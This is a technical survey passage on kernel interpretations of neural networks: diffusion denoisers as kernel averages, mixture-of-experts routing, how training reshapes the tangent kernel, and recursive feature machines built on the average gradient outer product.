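*Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) goes through this derivation, which gives a Nadaraya-Watson average of the training images with a Gaussian kernel whose width is the noise level.

In high dimension, one image usually dominates this average. Two CIFAR-10 training images are typically about 4,838 units apart. Even if the noise has a standard deviation of 500 brightness levels, about twice the full range, the original image has roughly 10²⁰ times the weight of a typical other training image.

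Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in step-by-step image generation. As the generated image gets closer to one training image, that training image's weight in the denoiser's average rises, which pulls the generated image closer still. With the exact denoiser, which is the average that minimises the training loss, the process ends at a copy of a training image. Real models also produce new images, so they must depart from this average.

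### How trained diffusion models depart from it

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the departure in convolutional networks to two constraints. The output at each pixel depends only on a patch around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. The best denoiser under these constraints is still a Nadaraya-Watson average, but computed separately for each pixel. The kernel compares the patch around the pixel with patches from every position in every training image, and the output is the weighted average of those patches' centre pixels. Different parts of a new image can therefore come from different training images.

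For example, if the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white image, the exact denoiser can generate only those two images. With 3 by 3 patches, the constrained denoiser can generate any image in which every pixel is black or white and matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The formula explained a median of 89% to 96% of the pixel variation (r²), depending on the dataset and network. They chose the patch size at each noise level to match the trained networks, but fitted nothing else. The formula even reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. At low noise the patches are only a few pixels wide, so each part of the image develops without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

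The agreement is weaker for a network that also has attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10 the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. Many of this network's images looked like more coherent versions of the formula's mosaics. Large image generators rely heavily on attention, so the theory probably describes them less well.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models whose pixels take one of K discrete values. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels but only 512 possible 3 by 3 patches, so even a small training set can cover most of the patches. The explanation weakens when the dataset is small and K or the patch is large. Once the patch covers the whole image, the model copies training images again.

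Other work looks for causes beyond architecture. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reviews explanations based on the training distribution and the randomness of the loss. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) shows in a two-dimensional example that errors in the denoiser suppress exact copying and produce a smoother result. It also finds that real models' predictions during generation move closer to the training data as the models get larger and train for longer.

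Whether a diffusion model memorises its training images also depends on the model's size. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts when a trained model will memorise by comparing the training loss of a denoiser that generalises with that of one that memorises as many images as its parameters allow.

The gap between training and test loss is widest at intermediate noise levels, according to *Beyond Sample Copying* and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026). This makes sense because the best prediction is close to the average of all images at very high noise, and close to the noisy image itself at very low noise. At intermediate levels, the prediction depends most on which training images the model draws on.

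### Expert routing

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The output is Σₘ gₘ(x)Eₘ(x), where Eₘ(x) is the output of expert m. The weights gₘ(x) are usually a softmax of the scores ⟨wₘ, x⟩, where wₘ is a learned vector for expert m. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel*, treat exp⟨wₘ, x⟩ as a kernel and the experts' outputs as labels.

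This match is looser than the one for attention. In the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, the labels are fixed data, and each belongs to a known input. Here the "label" Eₘ(x) changes with x, and the vector wₘ needn't correspond to any input. If this counts as a Nadaraya-Watson average, then so does any sum with softmax weights.

Zheng and colleagues used the comparison to design a new router, KERN, which sets negative scores to zero and divides by the length of the score vector instead of using softmax. They tested it in models with 520 million parameters and 64 experts, with eight active for each token. The table gives the loss on a collection of books, where lower is better.

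| Router | Loss, 512-token texts | Loss, 1,024-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| No experts, same number of active parameters | 3.443 | 3.245 |
| Softmax | 3.388 | 3.171 |
| Tanh | 3.339 | 3.122 |
| Sigmoid | 3.321 | 3.103 |
| KERN | 3.308 | 3.091 |

Of the four routers, only softmax has weights that sum to one over all the experts, as Nadaraya-Watson requires, and it performed worst. The comparison with kernel regression led to a better router, but that router is not better because it is a kernel average.

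## How does training change a network's kernel?

In the fixed-kernel regime, a network's random starting weights determine its kernel, and training only finds the coefficients. In most networks, training also changes the kernel in a way that depends on the labels. A small linear network shows how.

### A kernel that turns towards the target

Let f(x) = v(w · x), where v is a number and w is a vector with one entry per input coordinate. This is a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity. The gradient of f is w · x with respect to v and vx with respect to w, so the tangent kernel is

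K(x, z) = v²(x · z) + (w · x)(w · z)

The first term treats all directions alike. The second compares the inputs only along w.

Under gradient flow, v² and ‖w‖² both change at the rate −2Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ f(xᵢ), where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i, so the difference between them stays constant. If both start close to zero, they remain nearly equal. Now suppose the target is s(β · x), where β has length 1 and s is positive. A network that has learned this target has vw = sβ, so v² and ‖w‖² both equal s, and

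K(x, z) = s[(x · z) + (β · x)(β · z)]

The two terms are equal for two inputs that lie along β, so similarity in that direction counts double, while the second term is zero for inputs at right angles to β.

The table follows one case where the target is 4x₁, the two input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and w starts perpendicular to the target direction.

| Stage | v | w | Kernel weight on x₁z₁ | Kernel weight on x₂z₂ | Loss remaining |
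|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Early | 0.5 | (0.49, 0.10) | 0.49 | 0.26 | 88% |
| End | 2 | (2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0% |

At the start, the irrelevant coordinate counts twice as much in the kernel as the relevant one, because w happens to point along it. By the time the loss has fallen by 12%, w is within about 11 degrees of the target direction, and the relevant coordinate counts almost twice as much as the irrelevant one. The rest of training mostly makes the kernel larger.

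Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, derived the same final kernel for linear networks with many hidden neurons and small starting weights. In a network with L layers, this kernel weights the target direction L times as much as any other. Shan and Bordelon (2021) also explained why the kernels of deep linear networks align with the target, and found that this alignment occurs more generally.

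### When the trained kernel reproduces the network

Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change the predictions of ridgeless regression, because the constant cancels in k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y. So if a network's kernel takes its final shape while the output is still close to zero, and afterwards only grows in scale, the trained network makes the same predictions as ridgeless regression with its final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues call this process silent alignment. Unlike Domingos's theorem, it yields a kernel machine in the strict sense.

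They tested this on a two-layer ReLU network and 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They first whitened the images, transforming them so that the variance is equal in every direction. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. Regression with the trained kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not.

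Ordinary images are not whitened, and without whitening the trained kernel matches the network less well. In a linear network, w first turns towards a mixture of the target direction and the directions in which the inputs vary most, then turns back towards the target direction while the loss is falling. In ReLU networks trained on unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the kernel also kept changing as the loss fell. The trained kernel only approximated the network, though much better than the initial kernel did.

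### Doubling a direction may change nothing

In the linear network, the new kernel doesn't improve the predictions. If the only training input is (3, 4), which has length 5, then β = (0.6, 0.8). Without a ridge penalty, regression with the plain inner product predicts the label times (β · x)/5. The kernel that counts β twice gives the same prediction, because it doubles both the kernel value between x and the training input and the training input's kernel value with itself.

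With a ridge penalty, the two kernels no longer give the same prediction. At λn = 25, the plain kernel predicts the label times (β · x)/10, and the new kernel predicts the label times (β · x)/7.5, which is a third larger.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) proves a general version of this for the first gradient step in very wide linear networks, under a scaling that allows feature learning. Its kernel is the inner product of a layer's activities rather than of gradients. One step adds a term to this kernel that is aligned with the labels. The term grows with the square of the learning rate. It also grows with depth, in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 for the first three layers. Kernel ridge regression with the new kernel multiplies all the old predictions by the same factor, which is at least 1, and exactly 1 if λ = 0.

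Larger predictions undo some of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty, but they also amplify noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin studied when the benefit outweighs the added noise, using Gaussian inputs with extra variance in one direction. If there is no extra variance, or if that direction is unrelated to the target, no combination of step size and penalty beats the initial kernel with its best penalty. The step can help if the extra variance is large and the target depends strongly enough on that direction relative to the noise.

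These results concern linear targets, which the initial kernel can already learn from relatively few examples. Nonlinear networks can benefit more from a change in their kernel. For example, the fixed kernels that Ghorbani and colleagues studied need about d³ examples to learn x₁³ − 3x₁, whereas a kernel that has aligned with x₁ needs far fewer.

### How quickly the kernel improves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel of a 20-layer residual network during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). At various epochs they replaced the network with its first-order expansion around the current parameters, which freezes the kernel, and continued training the expansion. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the test error obtained with the initial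 kernel. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as training the original network for all 200 epochs.

They also tracked how fast the kernel's values changed, ignoring changes in overall scale. The values changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then slowly and at a steady rate. This also happened when they held the learning rate constant, so scheduled drops in the learning rate don't explain it.

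The expansion in this experiment starts from the trained network's predictions, so some of its accuracy comes from the network rather than the frozen kernel. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) avoided this by taking only the kernel and using it to train a new classifier from scratch. The classifier was a hard-margin support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The tasks were telling 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters, and Long averaged every result over ten runs.

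For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the trained kernel was much better than the initial one, and most of the gain came in the first few epochs. The convolutional network's initial kernel was already good on the digits. For much of training, the support vector machine using the network's current kernel had a much lower test error than the network itself, though the network later caught up. This comparison favours the support vector machine because it fits the training data completely, while the network is only partly trained at that point. Long interprets this to mean that the network first learns its kernel, then a classifier that uses it.

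Long also measured how sensitive the kernel was to small changes in an image, by comparing the image's gradient with that of a slightly altered copy. After one epoch, the kernel gave images shifted by one pixel, rotated or slightly enlarged a much higher similarity to the originals than before training. This similarity then declined, but in most cases it stayed above its initial level. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training data improved accuracy but did not make the kernel less sensitive to these changes. Larger learning rates produced better kernels, even when Long trained all the networks to the same loss.

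*TorchNTK* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares kernel values for pairs of handwritten 6s and 9s. During training, the values rose for pairs of the same digit and fell for pairs of different digits.

### How the kernel improves with more data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, studied how fast test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. On many tasks the error is roughly proportional to n^(−b), so a larger b means it falls faster. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used the scaling from the fixed-kernel theory so the network and its kernels would agree at infinite width.

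| Method | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Trained kernel, from a network trained on 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Trained kernel, from a network trained on 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

The network's advantage over its initial kernel therefore grows with the amount of data. The exponent stayed above 0.213 when Vyas and colleagues made the network four times narrower (0.276) or 16 times wider (0.279), and when they moderately changed the learning rate. With the number of examples fixed, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

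The exponents in the last two rows are low partly because the error starts low. A kernel from a network trained on 64,000 examples has a low error even when refitted on a few hundred, so additional examples have less left to improve. But the exponents do show that the error of such a kernel falls more slowly than that of a network that continues to learn from new data. When Vyas and colleagues refitted kernels on 500 examples, the error kept falling as they trained the underlying network on more data, up to about a million examples. When they trained the network and fitted the kernel on the same number of examples, the kernel matched the network.

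They also disputed that the kernel changes quickly and then slows down. In their experiments, the kernel barely improved for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch. After that, the error of a classifier refitted with the kernel fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot until the network had fitted more than 95% of its training data.

The two accounts are compatible. If the error is proportional to one over the square root of the training time, it halves between epochs 1 and 4 and again between epochs 4 and 16. The curve looks like a sudden improvement followed by a slow one on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In this case, each early epoch reduces the error more than each later one, but the kernel keeps improving throughout training.

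### A trained kernel for superconductors

The same pattern appears outside image classification. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) uses a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from only the proportions of its chemical elements. The paper then runs kernel ridge regression with the network's initial and trained kernels.

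| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Initial kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel nearly matches the network, but its tenfold advantage over the initial kernel is probably exaggerated. The average critical temperature is about 17.5 K, so predicting 0 K for every material would give a mean error of about 17.5 K, which is lower than the initial kernel's. A large enough ridge penalty brings all predictions close to zero, so a well-tuned initial kernel should do at least that well. Kaplan and colleagues also don't specify whether the errors they list are for materials held out from training.

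The kernel's main use was to explore what the network had learned. The kernel places CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, although the two compounds share no elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were far heavier than normal. The training labels contained no information about this property. Materials that are close under the kernel can still differ by about 20 K in critical temperature, so the kernel does not simply sort materials by the quantity the network predicts.

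### More change is not always better

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that how much a network's kernel changes during training is separate from how useful the change is, so a larger change need not mean better predictions. They measure the size of the change by how dissimilar the initial and trained kernels are, and its usefulness by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its infinite-width kernel.

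The main test compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which contain no general pattern to learn. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the size of the kernel change did not distinguish the two cases. The linear example suggests this is because the kernel gives extra weight to whichever direction best fits the training labels, and random labels also have a best-fitting direction.

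Göring and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on staircase functions, sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in which each term builds on the one before. With more than about 1,000 examples, these networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude. The kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error.

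This is good evidence that the size of the change predicts accuracy poorly, but it doesn't show that the change is unnecessary. A network whose kernel stayed exactly fixed would predict about as well as its initial kernel, so a network that does far better must have changed its kernel in some useful way. The measure of size combines the changes over all pairs of inputs, so a small change in the right direction could have little effect on it.

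Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that too much feature learning can lower test accuracy. They controlled its strength by multiplying a classifier's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c, so that a smaller c means stronger feature learning. They trained four networks on CIFAR-100 to more than 99% training accuracy, and all four had the highest test accuracy at an intermediate strength. For one of them, the best test accuracy rose from 53.57% at the usual setting, c = 1, to 59.76% at c = 1/16, but fell again at smaller values.

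Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network and two Gaussian classes. If feature learning is very strong, the neurons settle on directions early in training, while the output is still close to zero, and those directions partly reflect random variation in the training sample. If it is weak, the network overfits in the way a fixed kernel does. Their error bound has one term for each effect, and the sum is smallest at an intermediate strength. The theory assumes that training examples of the same class point in similar directions, which is unrealistic for photographs, but the experiments don't depend on that assumption.

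### Does the trained kernel explain the network?

The main objection to these experiments is that they are circular. Researchers obtain the trained kernel by training the network, usually on the same labels they then use to fit the kernel machine. The kernel machine's accuracy therefore describes the network but does not by itself explain why the network predicts well.

If a network's last layer is linear, a linear model on the trained network's gradient features can reproduce the network exactly, because those features include the activities of the last hidden layer. For example, the network f(x) = v(w · x) has gradient (w · x, vx) and parameters (v, w). Their inner product is 2f(x), so the output is a linear function of the gradient features. Kernel regression on the training data with the trained network's kernel may choose a different linear model, but it would be surprising if it did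 much worse than the network.

Vyas and colleagues fit the kernel machine to new examples, and it still matched a network trained on the same number of examples. So the kernel's accuracy doesn't depend on using the same labels both to learn the kernel and to fit the kernel machine. However, the kernel contains what the network learned from the first set of labels, and the result doesn't explain how the network learned it.

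*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the expected gap between training and test error for networks with a ridge penalty of strength λ. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the effective dimension of the trained kernel and n is the number of training examples. If the network is nearly linear in its parameters around the solution, each eigenvalue μ of the kernel contributes (μ/(μ + λ))² to D. For example, with eigenvalues 10, 10 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, D is about 1.97, because the third eigenvalue contributes less than 0.01. A network with millions of parameters can therefore have a small gap if training concentrates its kernel in a few directions.

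But we can compute D only after training, and the theorem doesn't explain why gradient descent would find a kernel with a small D. The test error in the theorem is also measured on new noisy labels at the training inputs, so it doesn't cover predictions at new inputs, inside or outside the hull.

A fuller explanation would predict the kernel from the data before training. Bhandarkar and Hanin's formula predicts the kernel after one gradient step in a linear network from only the inputs, the labels and the step size. For a fully trained linear network, Atanasov and colleagues' formula requires only the direction β, but finding β with ordinary linear regression already solves the task. Nonlinear networks have no comparably simple formula. One way to test a proposed rule for what they learn is to use it to build a kernel from the data, without a network, and check whether that kernel predicts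 as well as the trained network.

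## How is a kernel learned from data, and what does learning it gain?

A kernel method can learn its kernel by repeating two steps. It fits a predictor, then changes the measure of similarity to give more weight to the input directions that affect the prediction most. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for the second step and argued that the layers of trained networks follow the same formula. A revised version appeared in *Science* in 2024.

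### The algorithm

The formula uses the gradient ∇f(x) of the predictor with respect to its input, whereas the tangent kernel uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. Entry j of ∇f(x) measures how fast the prediction changes when input coordinate j changes. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) multiplies this gradient by itself and averages over the n training inputs:

AGOP(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

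For inputs with d coordinates, the AGOP is a d × d matrix. Its j-th diagonal entry is the predictor's average squared sensitivity to coordinate j, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the predictor varies most. For example, let f(x) = x₁², and let the two input coordinates be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient (2x₁, 0) averages to zero because positive and negative values cancel. The AGOP's top-left entry is 4 and its other entries are 0, which shows that f varies only with the first coordinate. Statisticians had long used the AGOP to reduce the number of input dimensions.

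The recursive feature machine (RFM) puts a matrix M into a Laplacian kernel:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Laplacian kernel. If only the top-left entry of M is nonzero, the kernel ignores every coordinate except the first. The algorithm is:

1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel regressor f to the training data with the kernel K_M.
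3. Compute the AGOP of f and make it the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, and keep the predictor that does best on held-out data.

Later versions often use the square root of the AGOP in step 3 and usually run for at most ten rounds. Each round only requires solving a linear system and averaging gradients, so there is no gradient descent. The labels affect M through f.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks with a small star in one corner, white for one class and black for the other. The first kernel regressor classified only 55.8% of test images correctly. After several rounds, M concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. Training accuracy was 100% in every round, so the whole gain came from the change in the kernel.

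### One relevant coordinate out of 100

Suppose 1,000 training inputs each have 100 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the label is x₁ + sin 2x₁. Any two inputs are about 14 apart in Euclidean distance, and the nearest training input to a typical new one is about 11 away. The chance that the new input is inside the convex hull of the training inputs is less than one in a trillion.

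Now let M have a single nonzero entry, for the first coordinate, so that each input is effectively one number. In one dimension, a new input falls outside the range of N training points with probability 2/(N + 1). It therefore falls between them with probability 1 − 2/1001, or 99.8%, which makes this an interpolation problem even though it looked like extrapolation in 100 dimensions. Near the middle of the range, the closest training point is about 0.001 away.

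Being inside the hull is neither sufficient nor necessary for accurate prediction. If M kept only the second coordinate, new points would fall between training points just as often, but the predictions would be worthless because x₂ is unrelated to the label. If M gave the 99 irrelevant coordinates a tiny weight instead of zero, nearly every new point would be outside the hull again, because rescaling coordinates doesn't affect hull membership, but the predictions would hardly change.

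A simplified RFM can learn the right direction from the data here. Its first fit is a linear regression, whose coefficient for x₁ is about 1.27 and whose other 99 coefficients are typically about 0.02 in magnitude. The AGOP of a linear predictor w · x is wwᵀ, so the new distance between two inputs is |w · (x − z)|, and the irrelevant coordinates account for only about 3% of its average square. The linear fit leaves about 23% of the variance of new labels unexplained. A second fit, with a narrow kernel along w, can follow the curve and leaves only about 5% unexplained, mostly because w is slightly off the right direction.

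A fixed rotation-invariant kernel would do much worse on the same data. The nonlinear part of the label starts at degree three, so such a kernel needs on the order of a million examples to learn it.

### Do network layers match the AGOP?

For a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW determines how much the layer stretches each direction of its input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues claim that WᵀW in a trained network is proportional to the AGOP of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. Later papers allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP.

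The earlier linear network f(x) = v(w · x), trained on the target 4x₁, ended with v = 2 and w = (2, 0), so the top-left entry of WᵀW is 4. The gradient is (4, 0), so the top-left entry of the AGOP is 16. The AGOP therefore needs a power to match WᵀW, in this case a square root. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first layer of a linear network with L layers needs the power 1/L, because weight decay makes all the layers stretch by the same amount and the stretches multiply.

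The measured agreement is often close. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces. The correlation between the entries of the first layer's WᵀW and those of the AGOP was 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for a necktie, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the deeper layers' starting weights, which makes agreement more likely because random starting weights don't follow the rule.

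The AGOP can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

An RFM, which has no network, learned almost the same features as the trained network's first layer. On 12 of the face tasks, the leading eigenvector of its matrix M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the first layer. This is good evidence that the rule describes what the first layer learns on these tasks. An RFM reweights only the input, though, so it doesn't reproduce what deeper layers learn.

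The theoretical support is weaker. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the proportionality in several special cases, including any network trained on a single example whose first layer starts at zero and is the only layer updated. Their theorem for deep ReLU networks assumes Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide layers above the first. It holds for any first layer, including an untrained one, so it can't explain why training would produce the proportionality.

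### A counterexample and an exact rule

Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that the match can fail almost completely, whatever power one uses. In their example, the input is (1, 1, 0, 0) nearly all the time and four random numbers from {0, 1, 2} the rest of the time. The label is τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with a small τ. At the common input, the gradient of this function is (τ, τ, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. But the network also has to compute x₃x₄, whose much larger coefficient requires larger weights on the last two coordinates.

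They trained a two-layer network with squared activations on this task, with τ = 0.02 and a random input only once in 100,000 examples. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, where 1 would mean the two matrices are proportional.

They also derived a rule that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero, so λW cancels the gradient of the average loss. Multiplying both by Wᵀ gives

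WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. In the counterexample, the cosine similarity between the two sides was 0.994. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the rule also generally matched trained networks better than the AGOP did. Its weakness is that it says little about the features before training converges, and for most of training its correlation with the weights was low.

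Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built an RFM that uses their rule instead of the AGOP. Its average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary RFM and 83.7% for the same kernel without learning. The accuracy of RFMs is therefore evidence that learning the kernel helps, but not that networks learn their kernels through the AGOP.

### How many examples a learned kernel saves

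A rotation-invariant fixed kernel needs about d^k examples to learn a degree-k polynomial of one direction in d dimensions. For degree four in 100 dimensions, that is about 100 million. If the direction is known, the same polynomial has one input and five coefficients, so a few dozen examples are enough, and nearly all of the 100 million are needed only because the direction is unknown.

In 2022, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved that one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network can be enough to find the directions the target depends on. For a polynomial of degree k that depends on r directions, the network needs on the order of d²r + dr^k examples. With r = 1, k = 4 and d = 100, that is about 10,000, compared with about 100 million for a fixed kernel. The theorem requires the target to have a quadratic part that involves all r directions, so it doesn't cover Ghorbani and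 colleagues' example, x₁³ − 3x₁, which has no quadratic part.

Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, worked out how one large step changes the kernel. They studied targets of the form g(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* has length 1, with Gaussian inputs and with the number of examples and neurons proportional to d. The kernel here is the average product of the hidden neurons' activities. If K₀ is this kernel before the step, the kernel afterwards is approximately

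K₁(x, z) = K₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)z), with Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ

This has the same form as the RFM's kernel, with Γ in place of M. When d is large, A is close to 1. B depends on the step size, the width and the average slope of g. With as many neurons as dimensions, an average slope of 1 and a step size of 3√d, B is about 9, so the new kernel gives the target direction about ten times the weight of any other.

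The calculation assumes that the average slope of g isn't zero. The average slope of x₁³ − 3x₁ is zero, so this step would give the network almost no information about the direction. Lobo and colleagues recount earlier work showing that, for most targets of the form g(⟨w*, x⟩), some methods need only a number of examples proportional to d.

*Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for functions that depend on a few unknown directions. The method uses the kernel k(Bx, Bz), where the matrix B reduces the d input coordinates to a smaller number, and fits B together with the regression weights. If the target depends on r directions and the kernel has smoothness s, the error falls at best almost as fast as n^(−s/(s+r)), and d affects only a constant factor. With s = 2, r = 1 and d = 100, halving the error takes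 about 2.8 times as much data, compared with 67 million times as much under the classical rate.

The theorem assumes that the fit finds the best possible B, which the algorithms can't guarantee. Huang and colleagues compared two algorithms. One solves for the regression weights exactly after each change to B, which is close to what an RFM does, and the other takes gradient steps on both the weights and B. The exact method was usually faster but got stuck more often, so they tried ten random starting matrices. In their simulations, the inputs had 50 coordinates and the target depended on three directions. Allowing fewer than three directions in B severely reduced accuracy, but with larger datasets, allowing 20 worked better than allowing exactly three.

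In experiments by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, RFMs learned parity functions from fewer examples than a fixed kernel that treats all coordinates alike would need. The inputs were corners of a 50-dimensional cube, and the label was the sign of a product of k coordinates. For k = 4, both the ordinary RFM and their version learned the function from 50,000 examples. There are 230,300 ways to choose four coordinates out of 50, so by the counting argument for fixed kernels, that kernel would capture at most 22% of such a function on average with the same number of examples.

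### What linear RFMs recover

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) showed in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* that an RFM whose predictors are all linear is a form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method for finding solutions with few nonzero parts.

Suppose there is one training input, (1, 2), with label 2, so the coefficients must satisfy z₁ + 2z₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8). Now let M be diagonal, so that it can only reweight coordinates, and rescale them by the fourth root of the AGOP. Each round then minimises the sum of squared coefficients, with each square divided by the absolute value of that coefficient from the previous round. The next solutions are (0.22, 0.89), (0.12, 0.94) and (0.06, 0.97). They approach (0, 1), which uses only one coordinate and has the smallest sum of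 absolute values of any solution. If the true coefficients are (2, 0), which fit the example just as well, the method converges to the wrong answer.

The same procedure can fill in missing entries of a matrix if the complete matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few of them. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy's fastest version handled matrices with millions of missing entries and was more accurate than deep linear networks. They also proved that the features in each layer of a deep linear network match a power of the AGOP, with a different power for each layer.

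These results assume that the predictor fits the data exactly. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) adds noise and a ridge penalty. It assumes that the inputs have equal variance in every direction and that the target is linear, with several outputs that depend on only a few input directions. With unlimited data, the first round finds the relevant directions exactly, and later rounds only change their weights.

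Their formulas show how this reduces noise. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the first fit keeps 91% of both the signal and the noise in every direction. If the small constant that keeps M invertible is 0.0001, then after one update the second fit keeps 90% in a relevant direction of strength 1 but only 9% in an irrelevant one.

With n examples, the learned matrix stays within about √(d/n), up to a constant, of the matrix that unlimited data would give in every round. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore reduces the bound on the error tenfold. The errors don't build up over the rounds, even though each round reuses the same data. A fixed linear kernel can already learn a linear target from a number of examples proportional to d, so learning the kernel reduces noise here but doesn't give the large reduction in examples needed that is possible for nonlinear targets.

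### When learning the kernel doesn't help

Learning a kernel of this kind gains nothing if the target depends equally on every direction. For f(x) = ‖x‖², the gradient is 2x. With inputs of variance 1 in every direction, the AGOP is 4 times the identity matrix, so the new kernel is the old one with a different width. Similarly, when 99 of 100 directions are relevant, Huang and colleagues' bound guarantees less than the classical rate does for a general function of all 100 coordinates.

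Sometimes the target has a simple structure that the first fit misses. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a fixed rotation-invariant kernel captures on average less than 1% of the target x₁³ − 3x₁. The predictor's gradients may be barely larger along x₁ than along other coordinates. If so, reweighting by them could amplify noise.

In *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025) studied when a kernel method can find the relevant coordinates, assuming unlimited data. Their model learns a weight for each coordinate together with the predictor. If the relevant and irrelevant coordinates are independent and the ridge penalty is small, the best weights are nonzero for exactly the relevant coordinates. But an optimiser may stop at other weights, and where it can stop depends on the kernel.

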